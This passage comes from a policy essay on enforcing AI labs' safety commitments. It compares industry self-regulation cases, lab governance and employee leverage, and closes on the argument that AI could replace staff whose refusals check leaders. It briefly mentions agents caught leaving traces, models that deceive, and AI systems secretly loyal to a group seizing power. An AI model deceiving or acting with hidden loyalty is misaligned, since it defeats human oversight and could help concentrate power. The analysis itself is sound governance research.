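Lawyers have an obvious reason to prefer the vaguer sentence, and there are signs that their preference is prevailing. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists a Frontier Compliance Framework beside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* says its contents "may serve some regulatory requirements" but are not designed to cover them all. A company with two documents can put what the law requires in one and its more ambitious plans in the other. This separation may be sensible, since the statutes and the policy cover different risks, but it could also make the more ambitious plans harder to enforce. The ban on misleading statements limits what a developer gains from the separation, because it applies to what the developer says about catastrophic risk in either document.

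Being candid about danger also carries legal risk. In November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law, and much of the opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consists of the companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's warning to investors, written that same week, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The suit may fail, because private plaintiffs under this law have to show that they lost money or property, but a cautious executive could still conclude that it is safer not to talk about danger. Investor law gives companies a reason to disclose it, because they can be liable for hiding a serious risk from shareholders.

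It is hard to tell how much companies have cut back their commitments because of liability. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, and the timing suggests a connection. But Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's main stated reason was competition, and xAI had changed "will" to "may" before Newsom signed the bill. Many frameworks were already vague when nobody could enforce them.

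Enforcement also makes the promises that remain more valuable. A developer's promise to test is more credible to its rivals if it can be fined for not testing. A hospital can plan better around a short list of enforceable promises than a long list of unenforceable ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky explains that he had hoped voluntary practices would become a "floor" for regulation if politicians grew more interested in AI risk. SB 53 partly fulfills that hope, since it requires every large developer to write the kind of document that Anthropic and OpenAI first wrote voluntarily. But although it specifies the topics a framework must cover, it sets hardly any minimum for what the company must promise about them.

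The best compromise is probably to be strict about statements of fact and lenient about plans. A company that says it tested a model when it didn't should face a heavy penalty. If a company announces that it intends to build a new safeguard by June, fails, and promptly admits it, the penalty should be small or zero, or the company will stop announcing its intentions. If legislators want a particular test to happen, they should require it of everyone, as the EU has done, instead of enforcing it only against companies that promised it.

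### Is this still binding without an authority?

Once an attorney general can fine a developer for ignoring its own framework, the developer's duty to follow the current text no longer depends on whether other developers accept it. The developer still writes the rules and can change them, so in Hart's terms it keeps the power of change while the state supplies adjudication. These laws are therefore poor evidence that norms can bind without an authority to enforce them, but they show that a voluntary promise can become enforceable without anyone rewriting it.

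Informal norms have more influence in negligence cases. Labs began testing for biological dangers before major releases, although no legislature had told them to, and criticised those that didn't report their results. This created a custom that a judge can use to decide what a careful developer would have done. The court imposes the penalty but takes much of the standard from developers' own practice, so a company may have to pay for falling short of it even if it never signed anything.

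The officials who enforce these laws still choose whom to pursue, and OpenAI complains that California Attorney General Rob Bonta has singled it out. But the company can take that complaint to a judge and appeal if it loses, and voters elect the attorney general.

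## Have other industries bound themselves without a regulator?

Chemical companies, nuclear operators, software makers, medical researchers and sellers of synthetic DNA have worked under safety rules that no legislature wrote. Some of these rules are decades old, so researchers have had time to measure their effects. Several relied on a *gatekeeper*, someone who controls something others need and can withhold it from anyone who breaks the rule.

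### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public came to distrust the whole chemical industry. The American manufacturers' trade association responded in 1989 by launching Responsible Care and making it a condition of membership. It contained over 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Members had to keep reducing their waste, but each decided by how much. Every year each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for falling short.

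King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could reduce pollution without penalties for members who fell short. American factories must report their emissions of certain toxic chemicals to the government, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business.

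The firms that joined were dirtier than their peers, and afterwards they improved more slowly than the firms that stayed out. The second finding is less certain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms. This was partly because that method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. But none of their tests showed that membership helped. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and non-members improved faster after 1990 while members improved at the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that membership helped dirty companies deflect complaints, since they could point to the programme.

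Later research made the programme look worse on pollution and better on safety. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants between 1988 and 2001. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction, though a second method gave only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. A likely reason for the difference between pollution and safety is that companies have more to lose from an explosion, which damages their own plant and attracts news coverage, than from a steady leak into a river.

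The industry also added outside checks. When Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported King and Lenox's results, industry spokesman Terry Yosie replied that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005 every member needed a certificate from an outside auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

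This is a reason to expect less from the Accord's external auditors. An auditor can truthfully certify that a company has a waste management system even if the company releases as much waste as before. The Accord likewise asks auditors to assess a developer's controls but sets no limit on how dangerous the developer's models may be.

### Nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By December the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on over a hundred interviews to describe the poor safety practices before the accident and how much INPO changed them. The title refers to the risk the operators shared, that an accident at the worst plant could end the whole industry.

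The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling wanted to know whether oil companies could copy INPO, so it described how INPO's inspections worked in about 2010. A team of around 20 people visited each of the 66 sites every two years. A third of the team worked permanently for INPO, a third were on loan from operators for at least a year and a half, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks at the plant, and INPO then graded the plant from 1 to 5.

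Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies and told them every site's grade, which the public never saw. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 meant a shutdown. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the executives whose plants got a 1.

This looks like social pressure of the kind Hart described, and the executives seem to have felt it. But two other institutions backed INPO. One is the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which can see the grades and charges lower premiums for the best plants. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover anyway. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports that NEIL covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities,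 so the company would have trouble finding another insurer. Federal rules also require operators to carry property insurance, so the insurer's power over them comes partly from the state.

The other institution is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. King and Lenox cite Rees's description of it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The best-known test of INPO's power came at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where employees were sleeping on the job. INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984, and they sent letters and scheduled extra visits when the company's answers fell short. The NRC did not order the plant to shut until 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs. After that, other operators took INPO much more seriously. But INPO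 had complained for more than two years before the shutdown, so peer pressure alone was evidently not enough.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not always watch the nuclear industry closely. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) describes how the industry resisted government inspections of its management, and how the NRC deferred to the initiatives of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the mid-1980s. A regulator that leaves difficult questions to a self-regulating industry may lose the ability to check how the industry answers them.

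Safety did improve. Since the 1980s, American plants have had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the National Commission reports a sixfold fall in a measure of radiation accidents. INPO's effect is hard to separate from the NRC's, because every operator belonged to INPO while the NRC was regulating them all. Most operators were also local monopolies, an advantage AI developers lack, so a company could lend its best engineer to a struggling plant in another state without losing customers to it. Wolak and Taylor, who credit INPO with thorough monitoring and strong incentives, warn that changes in the electricity industry have since created more conflict between a company's finances and public safety.

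### A deadline that vendors never accepted

Google's Project Zero is a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, most of it made by other companies. It sends the software's maker a private technical report and says that it will publish the details in 90 days, whether or not the maker agrees to the terms or fixes the flaw. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it.

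According to Google Project Zero (2019), a policy page that the team updated in July 2025, the same researchers had previously let vendors choose the date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. Vendors had little reason to hurry over a flaw their customers didn't know about. A fixed date gives them one, because customers will be angry if a flaw is published without a fix, and criminals may try to use it.

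Since February 2015, Project Zero has also offered vendors an extra 14 days if they promise a fix within that time. Of the 1,927 flaws it has tracked since then, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 in the extra 14 days. The other 60 became public without a fix, so the compliance rate is 96.9%. Vendors fixed about 85% within 90 days, almost the same share that Google (2015) reported for the first 154 flaws vendors had fixed. That share doesn't show how quickly vendors fix flaws within the 90 days, but Google Project Zero reports that some have become faster. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the regularity of its security updates. The deadline also seems to stop nearly all vendors from being very late.

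These are Google's own figures, and there is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline. Vendors may also have sped up for other reasons, and some prioritize Project Zero's reports over those from researchers who set no deadline. Even so, the change is large. Fixes sometimes took over half a year, and now almost none take more than 104 days. Willis (2020) makes the same comparison with the team's first year, 2014.

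The threat works partly because the team hardly ever withdraws it. Google had extended the deadline beyond its normal rules for only 10 of 2,103 flaws. The team also applies the policy to Google's own products. Of the 376 flaws it reported from 2019 to 2021, 60 were in Google's products, 96 in Microsoft's and 85 in Apple's (Schoen, 2022). If Google had exempted itself, its competitors could have accused it of using the deadline to hurt their business.

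Customers who did nothing wrong bear some of the risk when the team publishes a flaw before a fix exists. Google answers that such cases are few, that a fix usually follows soon, and that a criminal skilled enough to build an attack from one of these reports could probably build one without it. These claims are plausible, but Google is judging its own policy.

The arrangement resembles Hart's gunman more than his social rule. A vendor that works through the weekend to meet the deadline is *obliged* to, but it never promised Project Zero anything and may not think it owes the team a fix, though it probably owes one to its customers. Yet the deadline has acquired some features of a norm. Vendors complained when Google published a flaw two days before a fix was due, and Google introduced the 14-day extension in response. In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial in which it names the vendor,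 the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but withholds the technical details (Willis, 2025). AI developers could likewise disclose that an incident has occurred and publish the details later.

### No registration, no publication

Drug companies could once run several trials of a drug and publish only the favorable ones. A public register prevents this if it lists every trial before the results are known, because anyone can then ask about the trials that were never published. In 1997 Congress required such a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, but made registration compulsory only for trials on serious or life-threatening conditions.

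In September 2004 a committee of editors from leading medical journals announced that its journals would not publish unregistered trials. Trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 had to register before the first patient joined, and trials already under way had until 13 September. The register had to be free to search and controlled by a non-profit body. At the time only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified, according to *The ICMJE and URM*, a history of the committee's work.

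After ignoring calls for registration for decades, researchers registered their trials within months. The number of registered trials rose 73%, from 13,153 on 20 May 2005 to 22,714 on 11 October, according to Zarin, Tse and Ide's *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (2005). Ganguli reports in *A Question of Quality* that universities rushed most to meet the deadline. Public Citizen's *A Policy Study of Clinical Trial Registries and Results Databases* puts the number of registered trials at more than 40,000 by 2007.

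Much of the rule's power comes from its timing, because a company has to decide whether to register a trial before it knows the result. A company that expects to hide a bad result would prefer not to register, but if it doesn't and the drug works, it can't publish the good result in a journal that doctors read. The editors could enforce the rule without any authority over trials because they were only deciding what to print.

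Journals did enforce the registration rule. NATAP's *Pharmaceutical firms disclosing more data more completely* reproduces a *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial about Robert Motzer, a cancer researcher whose paper the journal rejected because the trial was inadequately registered. The problem could presumably be fixed, since the journal published a trial of the same drug by Motzer in the same issue as the editorial.

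But companies and researchers complied only as far as the editors checked. In the summer of 2005, companies left the field for a trial's main outcome blank in 24% of their new entries, so they could still choose afterwards which result to call the main one. Many researchers also registered late. *When are clinical trials registered?* (Harriman and Patel, 2016) examined 108 eligible trials published in one family of journals in 2013 and found that only 33 had registered before enrolling anyone. The journals had published the other 75 anyway. The rate was higher in more recent samples, at 59% of rheumatology trials and 69% of Swiss trials, according to *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*.

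Governments eventually took over part of the work. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* shows that registrations on one large Japanese register peaked around the editors' deadline, then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years. They did not rise quickly until April 2009, when new government guidelines on research ethics took effect. In 2007 the US Congress extended compulsory registration to many more trials and added fines.

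### Screening orders for DNA

A laboratory can email a genetic sequence to a company and get the DNA back by post. The same service could supply parts of a dangerous virus. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to a common protocol. They compare every order for a gene with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and have an expert review any match. They check who the customer is, refuse orders with no legitimate explanation, and keep records for years in case investigators need them.

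The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Coverage of 80% would bring most of the benefit if the problem were pollution from chemical plants, but someone who wants to build a virus needs only one company that doesn't screen. A company outside the consortium that skips the checks can also sell faster and more cheaply.

Outsiders normally can't see whether a company has screened an order, so there are no good compliance figures. The closest substitute is an experiment in which MIT researchers, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, 36 of which sent them. The orders were legal and the fragments were harmless as delivered, so a supplier that filled one had not necessarily broken the protocol. But the result suggests that screening was easy to evade, even at companies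 that did it.

The US government issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010 and expanded it in 2023. In 2024 the White House issued a stronger policy, under which scientists with federal grants could buy DNA only from companies that screened. The policy had leverage because many laboratories, and therefore many suppliers, depend on federal money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026 no federal law required sellers in general to screen, although it was already illegal to possess some pathogens without permission. The European Commission had proposed a compulsory system in December 2025. Many companies in the consortium want such laws because they would also bind the rivals that undercut them.

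### Which rules needed an authority?

| | Who had to comply | Could others see a breach? | Gatekeeper | Regulator in reserve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | About 160 firms | Emissions yes, management practices hardly | None | Not for the codes themselves | More pollution than comparable plants, but fewer accidents |
| INPO | 26 companies | Yes, through inspections | The insurer | Yes, with the power to close plants | Much safer plants, though nobody knows how much INPO contributed |
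| Project Zero | Any software maker | Yes, the team knows whether a fix exists | None, but the team controls when the details come out | None | 97% of flaws fixed in time, with the extension |
| Trial registration | Thousands of companies and universities | Yes, the register records the date | Leading journals | Limited until 2007 | 73% more trials in five months, many of them registered late |
| DNA screening | A few dozen members | Rarely | None, though research funders could be one | Mostly guidance | Unknown, but easy to evade in a test |

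Project Zero is the clearest case of a rule that worked without any authority. Trial registration comes close, although the editors relied on a register that the government had built and paid for. INPO, which people cite most often as successful self-regulation, depended the most on a regulator. Responsible Care and DNA screening had no gatekeeper and little regulatory backing, and their results are the weakest. Five cases are too few to prove a pattern, and the accident figures for Responsible Care don't fit it well. But Andrew King drew similar conclusions from his own research. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes use outside groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, often have third parties check compliance, and give members somewhere to negotiate new rules.

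Small groups do better when competitors have to keep each other honest through repeated dealings, but group size mattered less for the journals because they acted as gatekeepers. They reached thousands of researchers who had never heard of one another. Each researcher needed only to believe that the editors would refuse an unregistered trial, and did not have to trust rivals.

AI developers meet some of these conditions. Few companies develop frontier models, and like the nuclear operators, they could all suffer if one of them caused a disaster. The law provides some backing, since California can fine a developer for ignoring its own framework and the EU can fine one for inadequate testing. Outsiders can see when a developer releases a model and whether it publishes a report, but not what it does with the model before release. Developers also compete fiercely. The National Commission thought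 that oil companies might resist an INPO of their own because inspectors from rival firms would see their technical secrets and because they feared antitrust claims, and AI developers have both problems. The commission also insisted that such a body be independent of the industry's lobbyists.

### Who could be the gatekeeper for AI?

A good gatekeeper has something every developer needs, can tell whether a developer has complied, and loses little by turning one away. A leading journal, for example, loses almost nothing by refusing a paper because it receives far more than it can print.

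Cloud providers control computing power, which developers need more than anything else, and they are the only candidates that could act before a model exists. A provider could require a customer to register its planned safety tests before a large training run, much as the editors made researchers register their trials. This would make it harder for the developer to choose a flattering way of counting the results. But refusing OpenAI or Anthropic would cost a provider billions of dollars in revenue. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic, so these providers would be policing companies they partly own. Google, Meta and Musk's company also run their own data centres, so no outside provider could hold them to the rule there. A rule that only some developers had to follow would disadvantage those developers, and they would probably complain that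 their suppliers were colluding with their rivals.

Insurers have better incentives, because they pay when something goes wrong. They could charge less for a developer with a good audit, as NEIL does for a plant with a good grade. The external audits under the Accord could supply the information if developers let insurers read them. But a developer doesn't need insurance the way a nuclear operator does. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can cover ordinary losses itself, and no insurer could cover the worst ones. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which suggests that they would rather avoid the risk than manage it. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base a price. They would have much more power if a law required developers to carry insurance, but much of that power would then come from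 the law, as it does for nuclear plants.

Large customers are probably best placed to enforce rules about release. A bank or a hospital chain can write into its contract that the developer must supply an independent evaluator's report on every new version, and it can buy from a competitor if the report doesn't come. Switching loses it little while several models are about equally good. One hospital's demands won't move a developer, but the same clause in the contracts of most large hospitals and banks might. A government has even more influence as a buyer, and can use it without a new statute. But customers mostly care about harm to themselves. A hospital will want proof that a model gives safe advice, but may not ask whether the same model helps strangers make weapons. Customers also can't put conditions on buying a model that the developer uses only internally.

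Outsiders could also copy Project Zero. Independent researchers can test a released model without the developer's cooperation, tell the company what they found, and set a date for publication. The Nightingale researchers already caught OpenAI's agents on the German wiki from traces the agents left. A deadline would work best for faults that a developer can fix quickly, like a missing safeguard. If the fault is a tendency to deceive that nobody knows how to remove, the developer can only restrict or withdraw the model, and 90 days' notice will not make that easier. The researchers would also need legal protection, since a developer that controls access to its model can close their accounts.

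## What changes when a few people hold authority inside a lab?

Customers and insurers have some influence over how a lab handles a model it wants to sell, but very little over how it handles a model it uses only internally. Whether the lab keeps its promises about an internal model depends on who in the lab can decide to break them, and on whether anyone can overrule or dismiss that person.

### Who can overrule the chief executive?

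Shareholders of an ordinary public company elect its directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. All five leading American labs differ from this arrangement in some way.

| Lab | Who controls the votes | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Publicly traded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk, with over 82% at listing | In effect, only Musk | Since June 2026 |
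| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about three-fifths | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Since 2012 |
| Google (part of Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly more than half between them | The board, which Page and Brin can replace | Since 2004 |
| Anthropic | Seven founders, with 50.1% on most matters | The board, most of which a separate trust elects | Since November 2026 |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation, which appoints every director | The board, which the foundation can replace | No |

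Musk has the most secure control. He is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). Only the holders of SpaceX's class B shares can remove him, Wang and Binnie report in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (2026), and Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* puts his share of those at about 94%. Most shareholders can't sue either, because Texas law lets the company block suits by holders of less than 3% of its stock, and an arbitration clause rules out class actions. In 2025 Musk told Tesla's investors that he wanted enough control to steer that company, but not so much that they couldn't throw him out "if I go crazy", a power that SpaceX's other shareholders don't have.

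At Meta and Google, the founders' shares carry extra votes, a model the two companies pioneered, according to Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle complaints about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the subject at annual meetings. Because of Zuckerberg's extra votes, those shareholders couldn't win a vote he opposed.

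Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. The founders jointly own one share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, however much stock anyone else buys. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the share follows the public's votes if most of the founders can't agree, and lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. So if only three were left, two people could direct a majority of the votes.

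The founders cannot use their shares to elect most of Anthropic's board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes four of the seven directors. The trust cannot directly dismiss CEO Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, though a board majority ordinarily could.

The trust is hard to assess from outside. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions under undisclosed terms. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis written before the listing, adds that the trustees choose their own successors. One of the trust's four board seats was then empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Amodei, the chief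 executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so the vacancy gave him the deciding vote on many questions.

OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of the company, but its power over the company's board comes from a special class of share. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the foundation would keep this power even if it sold its whole stake. That could make it more impartial about profits. But nine of the foundation's eleven directors currently also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring. Most of the people who can dismiss the company's directors are therefore company directors themselves.

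A public listing gives investors more information and lets them sue over false statements, but Anthropic warned buyers that they generally could not affect the outcome of any vote. A listing may also add commercial pressure, since employees own shares and care about the price. OpenAI added two bank CEOs to its boards in July as it considered listing in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

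Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, which must consider other people's interests as well as their shareholders'. But The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* notes that the board decides how to weigh those interests. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough holding sue over that decision, so members of the public can't sue if they think the board has ignored safety.

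### Four days in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's board had more formal power over its chief executive than most boards do, because it ran the non-profit that controlled the company and no investor could outvote it. On 17 November, four of its six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was also a director. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave hardly any details.

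Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars but had no board seat, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed him. Altman returned within four days, and three of those four directors lost their seats.

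OpenAI later commissioned an outside review. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the review found that the board had removed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of safety concerns. It also found that the directors had the right to remove him, but that his conduct did not require them to.

The employees did not deny that the board could dismiss Altman, but they threatened to quit, which they were also entitled to do. The board kept its authority over his job throughout, and used it first to dismiss him and then to reinstate him. It had no authority over whether the staff stayed, however, and without them the company would have been worth very little.

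A board might still win a dispute like the one at OpenAI under different circumstances. OpenAI's directors hadn't explained why they dismissed Sam Altman, and the dismissal threatened a deal in which many employees were about to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. A board that published evidence of a broken safety promise might have kept more of the staff on its side. To do that, it would need to have the evidence, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

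### A promise from someone nobody can fire

Concentrated control has advantages for a safety norm. If Zuckerberg promises a rival that Meta will hold back a model for three months, the rival needn't worry that investors will replace him in the second month with somebody who releases it. The chief executive of an ordinary company can't give that assurance. A founder with this much control can also make the promise without persuading a committee, and if he expects to run his company for decades, he may care more about keeping his rivals' cooperation than a manager who expects to leave in three years would.

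If Zuckerberg changes his mind, nobody at Meta can stop him. In July 2024 he wrote that Meta was committed to open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. The second position may well be safer, so a quick reversal isn't always bad, but it is a problem for anyone who made plans around the first.

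Douglass North and Barry Weingast described a similar problem in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). English kings before 1688 had trouble borrowing because nobody could make them repay. After the revolution that year, Parliament controlled the Crown's finances and could prevent a default. Government debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, and the interest rate fell by about half during the 1690s. War with France explains why the government wanted to borrow so much more, but lenders would normally charge a heavily indebted government higher interest. North and Weingast concluded that the Crown's promises became more believable because Parliament could now enforce them.

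If this is right, a founder who wants rivals to believe him should give someone the power to overrule him. Anthropic's founders have partly done this by letting a trust choose most of the directors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and notes that the founders helped select the first trustees.

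### Is the company still a separate promisor?

If Musk announces that SpaceX will let outsiders test every new model, it isn't obvious that SpaceX has made a promise distinct from Musk's own. The two are legally separate, so a customer with a contract could enforce it against SpaceX even after Musk had sold his shares or died. SpaceX also meets Peter French's condition for a corporate decision, because its own rules let Musk commit the company.

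According to List and Pettit's theory of group agents, a board's procedure may lead it to a decision that most of its members did not want. This cannot happen if one person settles every question. The company will then be as consistent as he is, but its judgements will simply be his. List and Pettit discuss Hobbes's idea that a crowd becomes one person by authorising a single man to speak for it, and they think that describing such a group adds little to describing the man.

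A hospital that relied on the company's promise can still complain if it is broken, and Musk cannot waive the hospital's claim. He also can't easily blame "the company" for a decision that everybody knows he made. But nobody inside the company can insist on the promise against his wishes. A practical test is whether a company could keep a promise that the person in charge wanted to break. SpaceX could do so only if a court or a regulator forced it to. At Anthropic, the trust's directors could in principle outvote the founders, so the company more plausibly makes promises in its own right.

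One-person control is more damaging to a shared practice, which needs many people who treat the rule as their own standard. Hart accepted that a legal system could exist in which only the officials took this attitude and everyone else just obeyed, but he compared such a society to sheep who might end up in the slaughterhouse. In a lab like this, engineers would test models for as long as the chief executive told them to, and they would have no objection of their own if he told them to stop.

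Hart also explained why a habit of obeying one person doesn't carry over to his successor. He imagined a country whose people habitually obey a king, Rex. When Rex dies, their habit gives his son no right to make laws. For that they need a rule about the office, which they can accept before they know who will hold it. A testing norm that depends on a founder's orders has the same weakness. Anthropic has planned for succession. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that once the founders' share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a newcomer to take over the board at once. But the new directors will keep up the testing only if they also think the company should.

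Bocchiola and Ceva (2023), in *Institutional Operability*, give another reason to care about the people below an institution's leaders. They consider a hospital whose surgical clinic has attracted many complaints. Its managers could check whether the staff followed the regulations. Bocchiola and Ceva think this is useful but incomplete, because regulations can't cover every circumstance and an institution also relies on its officeholders to question and answer one another. They write about public institutions and leave companies for later work, but the idea seems to apply to a lab. A safety researcher who can ask a product manager why she shortened a test, and who expects a proper answer, may find a problem that the safety framework never mentioned. If only the chief executive's opinion counts, the researcher has less reason to ask and the manager has less reason to answer.

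### Employees as enforcers

Employees often know what their lab has promised and can see whether it keeps those promises. In 2023, employees at one lab also showed they could reverse a board's decision, though they used that power to reinstate a chief executive, not to enforce a safety rule.

In July 2026 senior employees of several labs signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which acknowledged the pressure on each lab not to slow down alone. This is better evidence of a shared standard than a company's press release, because the signatories worked for competing labs and were describing their own industry. But it isn't evidence that the labs will resist that pressure, and no lab is publicly known to have changed a training or release decision because of the letter. Amodei's essay two months later had nearly the same title, so the letter may have influenced him, or he may already have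 agreed with it. The consumers suing the labs for collusion have cited the letter, which may make employees more reluctant to sign another.

An employee gives up more by resigning than by signing a letter, but doesn't necessarily achieve more. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very capable AI systems. Fortune reported the following May that the team had never received it. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team. The resignations drew attention to the problem, but OpenAI did not provide the promised computing power.

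Employees have won some other disputes. Also in May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign the agreement. Within a week of the report, OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it withdrew that promise in 2025.

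In both cases the employees objected to something specific that the company could give up without much loss. Delaying a flagship model would be a much greater loss for a lab, and there is no clear public example of employees forcing one to do it.

An employee who can't persuade her managers may want to report her concern outside the company. Under California's SB 53, developers can't punish employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the statute, to the attorney general. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates. Since the statute requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, a safety researcher can report her company for breaking a promise in that document. The statute helps her less if her chief executive made the promise on social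 media, and it helps engineers whose jobs don't involve these risks even less. Staff may also hesitate to report after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and two other safety employees, whatever the reasons were.

### If AI can do the employees' work

All of this assumes that a lab needs its employees. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove that need. Leaders have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers, and if enough of them refuse, he fails. If AI systems could replace soldiers and officials, people's refusal would no longer stop him. *AI-Enabled Coups* is mainly about the risk of a small group seizing control of a country, perhaps with AI systems that are secretly loyal to it. But the argument also applies to a chief executive who wants to break a safety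 promise.

A hypothetical lab has 1,000 employees and needs any 600 of them to train and release a model. If 401 refuse, it cannot go ahead. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the work, the lab needs only 60 people, and stopping it would take 941 refusals. In practice, staff would have even less power, since the lab could dismiss most of them and keep 60 who agreed with the chief executive.

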